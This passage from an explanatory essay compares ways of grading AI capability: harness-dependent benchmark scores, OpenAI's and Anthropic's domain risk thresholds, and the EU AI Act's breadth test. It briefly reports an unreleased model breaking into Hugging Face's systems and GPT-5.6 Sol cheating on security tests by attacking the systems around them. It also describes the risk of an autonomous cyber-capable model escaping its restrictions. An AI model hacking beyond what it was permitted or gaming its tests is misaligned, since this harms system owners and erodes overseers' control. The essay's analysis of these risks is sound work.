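LoGos is an intermediate case because it needed KataGo only during training. Whatever strength it has is therefore its own, as it is for professionals who study with KataGo.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, the choice of harness made a large difference to a prominent result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of unfamiliar interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published two scores for OpenAI's new model on the day of its launch:

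- **62.7%** with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models.
- **99.9%** with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, meaning the information it has available as it works.

Both scores belong to the same model on the same date, so the gap of 37 percentage points doesn't represent progress over time. ARC Prize uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, which is sensible if the aim is to compare them under equal conditions. The higher figure is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features, and it fits Burnell's recommendation to test the whole system.

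These features manage information, but Astra still had to choose the actions itself. It therefore deserves much more credit for its 99.9% than a language model would for repeating KataGo's moves in the earlier example. But if the features made up for a weakness in memory, Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably call them a contortion. The two scores don't show whether Astra would do as well on longer tasks, where such help might be less effective.

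The scores became part of an argument about whether AGI had arrived. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only of the higher score. The Next Web was right to object to giving the model all the credit, but its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026), is too strong, since the harness couldn't have played the games without a model. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, and Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reported that Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

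Agreeing on a harness wouldn't settle the argument. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, counts the kind of abstract reasoning that the ARC-AGI benchmarks test as part of on-the-spot reasoning, which contributes at most 10% of the total score. GPT-5 already had seven of those ten points in 2025, so even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 could add no more than three percentage points to its total, and its score for memory storage would still be zero.

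## Levels defined for one domain in safety policies and law

Some AI developers grade their models separately in each domain. OpenAI, for example, has separate levels for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for speeding up AI research. Unlike a Go rating, these levels depend on the harm an ability would make possible, so a model can reach one without outperforming people.

### OpenAI's levels for cybersecurity

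OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on abilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The levels for cybersecurity are:

- **High:** the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them.
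- **Critical:** a model equipped with tools can find and exploit *zero-days* of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

A model at the High level makes existing kinds of attack much easier or more common, so OpenAI requires safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

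These definitions are more complete than "strong at cybersecurity". They name the domain and the standard of success, and the Critical definition counts the model's tools as part of the system. They measure the model against the computer systems it would have to break into, rather than against a class of people. They are still vague in places, since OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

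### The first model at Critical

OpenAI began treating its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in an operating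 system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

The expert-led tests are the most relevant, because the Critical threshold requires finding unknown flaws. But one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI must have relied partly on judgement or on evidence it didn't publish. The published results are evidence of what Astra can do, but they don't establish whether it is superhuman, because they compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol and not with human hackers.

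A safety policy can also reasonably require weaker evidence than a claim of superhuman play would. Wrongly rating a model Critical wastes OpenAI's time and annoys some customers, but wrongly leaving it at High may lead the company to release something dangerous. OpenAI therefore has good reason to add safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached Critical, even though the same kind of evidence wouldn't prove that a Go program is the best in the world.

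OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, although the model had reached the Critical level. The 2025 framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI delayed parts of the work and then decided that its new safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Only a small group of testers initially had access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

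A company can therefore keep the definition of a level and change what follows from it. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The definitions may change as well. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

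### Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns new ones.

*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, defines a model as having CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded it in 2026, so that a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a higher bar.

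In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections, again on the basis of CB-1. In its June system card for Mythos 5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic said the judgement about CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged it to be below CB-2.

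Mythos 5.2, released in November, was also below CB-2, although people who used it in tests said it helped them a great deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September model.

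However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. It was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but a world-leading specialist also needs to recognise which ideas are new and would work. This weakness is a sensible reason to treat CB-1 as reached but not CB-2, since a novice following an established method needs much less of this judgement.

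Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what score would have changed it. Without such a figure, each new model can score slightly higher than the last without any of them being judged to reach the threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same decision for Mythos 5.1, pointed out that it depended heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Go ratings don't have this problem, because a program can play thousands of games and anyone can count the wins.

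### Consequence and rank

Unlike percentiles and Elo ratings, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds mostly concern *uplift*, the difference a system makes to what people can achieve:

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success without it),

where P is a probability.

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of carrying out some cyberattack alone and a 31% chance with a model's help, while an expert has a 60% chance alone and a 62% chance with the model. The model working by itself has a 40% chance, so it is worse than the expert. If 1,000 novices and ten experts each try once, the model's help adds about 300 successful attacks by novices and 0.2 by experts. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system that performs worse than experts can still have very large consequences, mostly because of the number of people it helps.

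Rank and consequence can therefore come apart in both directions.

| System | Superhuman at its task? | Passes a safety threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, in normal play | No |
| Imaginary adviser that helps novices make known weapons but knows less than specialists | No | Yes, CB-1 |
| Imaginary program that attacks well-protected systems better than any hacker | Yes | Yes, Critical |
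| Go program that plays like a beginner | No | No |

No Elo rating, however high, would move AlphaGo into the third row, because even a program that could give AlphaGo Zero nine handicap stones could still only win at Go.

The policies still compare AI with people. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and CB-2 now refers to world-leading specialists. These comparisons matter because an ability's likely effects depend on how many people already have it. Very few people can develop a new biological weapon, so software that could replace them would remove one of the main obstacles. If millions of people already had the skill, software with the same ability would add much less danger.

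The level therefore depends on the state of the world as well as the model. If defenders fixed most of the flaws that Astra can find, a model with the same skills might no longer meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI accounts for one such change in the world by comparing the help a model gives novices in biology with the tools available in 2021. Otherwise, a dangerous model could seem harmless because an earlier model already offered the same help.

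Even people who agree about a model's abilities may disagree about its effects. In the July system card, Anthropic said that Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration of AI research. Mowshowitz disputes a similar decision about Mythos 5.2. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. The estimate was for a somewhat different internal model, so it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about the effects of using the model inside a company. Testing the model alone can't reveal those effects.

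The thresholds also apply to a model's underlying ability, even when safeguards keep some customers from using that ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so a Fable customer may be unable to get dangerous help that the model could give. Anthropic still has to assess that ability, because someone might steal the model or find a way around the safeguards.

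### The European Union's test of breadth

The European Union's AI Act (2024) instead defines a category by generality. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Developers of these models must, among other duties, document them and publish a summary of the training data.

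The Act doesn't set a minimum number of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model can meet these criteria without qualifying, or qualify without meeting them. For example, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations that only transcribes speech generates text but doesn't qualify, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

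The Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include one trained specifically to play chess or video games. An AlphaGo-like system would be excluded for the same reason. AlphaGo Zero may have met the rule's computing condition, since OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* put its training at more than 10^23 operations, but it can only play Go. The Act requires a general-purpose model to be competent at a wide range of tasks, so greater skill at Go alone would not qualify it.

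KataGo presumably wouldn't be covered either, because it plays only Go, though on many board sizes and under many rule sets. LoGos, a language model that researchers trained on Go, is more likely to be covered because it can also do mathematics and programming. The law could therefore treat two equally strong Go systems differently because of what else they can do.

AlphaGo would still be an AI system under the Act, which regulates systems outside this category mainly by their use. The Act sets strict rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but few or no requirements would apply to a program that plays Go for entertainment or research.

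The Act's stricter tier, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", is again defined by rank. These models have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The comparison is with other models, so the standard rises as the best ones improve. To make the rule easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

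A regulator can also use breadth and computing power to decide which developers must assess their models, and then use consequences to decide what those developers should look for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, combines computing thresholds with categories of systemic risk. One category is cyber offence, which includes making large-scale attacks much easier for malicious people.

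### The case for domain thresholds

A breadth test can miss a dangerous model that is specialised for biological design. For example, a model might be trained only on genetic sequences, using 10^24 operations, to propose new sequences with chosen properties. It would meet the computing condition in the Commission's rule, but it wouldn't generate language and would perform only a narrow range of tasks. It would probably not count as a general-purpose model, even if it could help somebody make a virus more dangerous. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which could put this one outside the law.

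A threshold for biological weapons applies to such a model as easily as to a chatbot. It excludes AlphaGo and a small language model that can do hundreds of harmless things badly. Thresholds for specific abilities also help developers decide what to do next. A developer who learns that a model can find zero-days knows to restrict that ability and warn the makers of the software, but learning that the model is general gives no such guidance.

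OpenAI and Anthropic, however, wrote these thresholds for their own models. A university laboratory that built the biological model would not have to follow either company's policy. The companies also decide whether a threshold has been crossed, and they can reword the thresholds. A law could apply the same kind of threshold to every developer, but officials would need difficult and possibly dangerous tests to enforce it. Counting the operations used in training is much easier, and a developer can do it in advance.

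### The case for a breadth test

Domain thresholds cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a category only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this limits the policy to specific, named things that might go wrong. The objection is strongest for general models, because their makers can't list everything people will do with them. A breadth test brings such a model under supervision before anybody has identified a particular danger.

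Testing each ability separately can also miss risks that come from combining them. Suppose an attack requires tricking an employee, exploiting a software flaw, and staying hidden for several days. If a model has a 50% chance of managing each step, and the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If each chance rises to 80%, the attack succeeds 51% of the time, about four times as often. A policy that triggers a warning only when a single ability reaches 90% would miss this change.

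OpenAI's framework partly covers the problem. Its entry for High cybersecurity warns that a model with this capability that can also work for long periods without direction might escape its technical restrictions, which would undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. But the framework lists long-range autonomy only as a "research category", without its own High and Critical levels.

This is a good argument against testing each ability alone, but a weaker one against domain thresholds in general. OpenAI's second condition for Critical cybersecurity covers a whole attack, from a broad goal to its execution, so a test of that outcome would include the model's planning and persistence as well as its technical skill. A breadth test identifies models in which dangerous combinations of abilities are more likely, but it doesn't measure how abilities combine, so someone still has to look for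 the combinations themselves.

Neither approach measures whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra is at the higher cybersecurity level. OpenAI ran these tests itself in one simulated setting, so they don't show that Astra is safe in general.

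OpenAI has since proposed using a broad measure as well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, the company calls for limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people". It suggests basing shared thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

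(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ" and says it should be used alongside other evaluations.

A breadth test such as perplexity is attractive mainly because it might detect general progress before anyone knows which dangerous ability will come with it. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how accurately they answer questions about viruses or software flaws, and perplexity alone doesn't show how either model compares with people. AlphaGo has no perplexity in this sense because it doesn't predict text.
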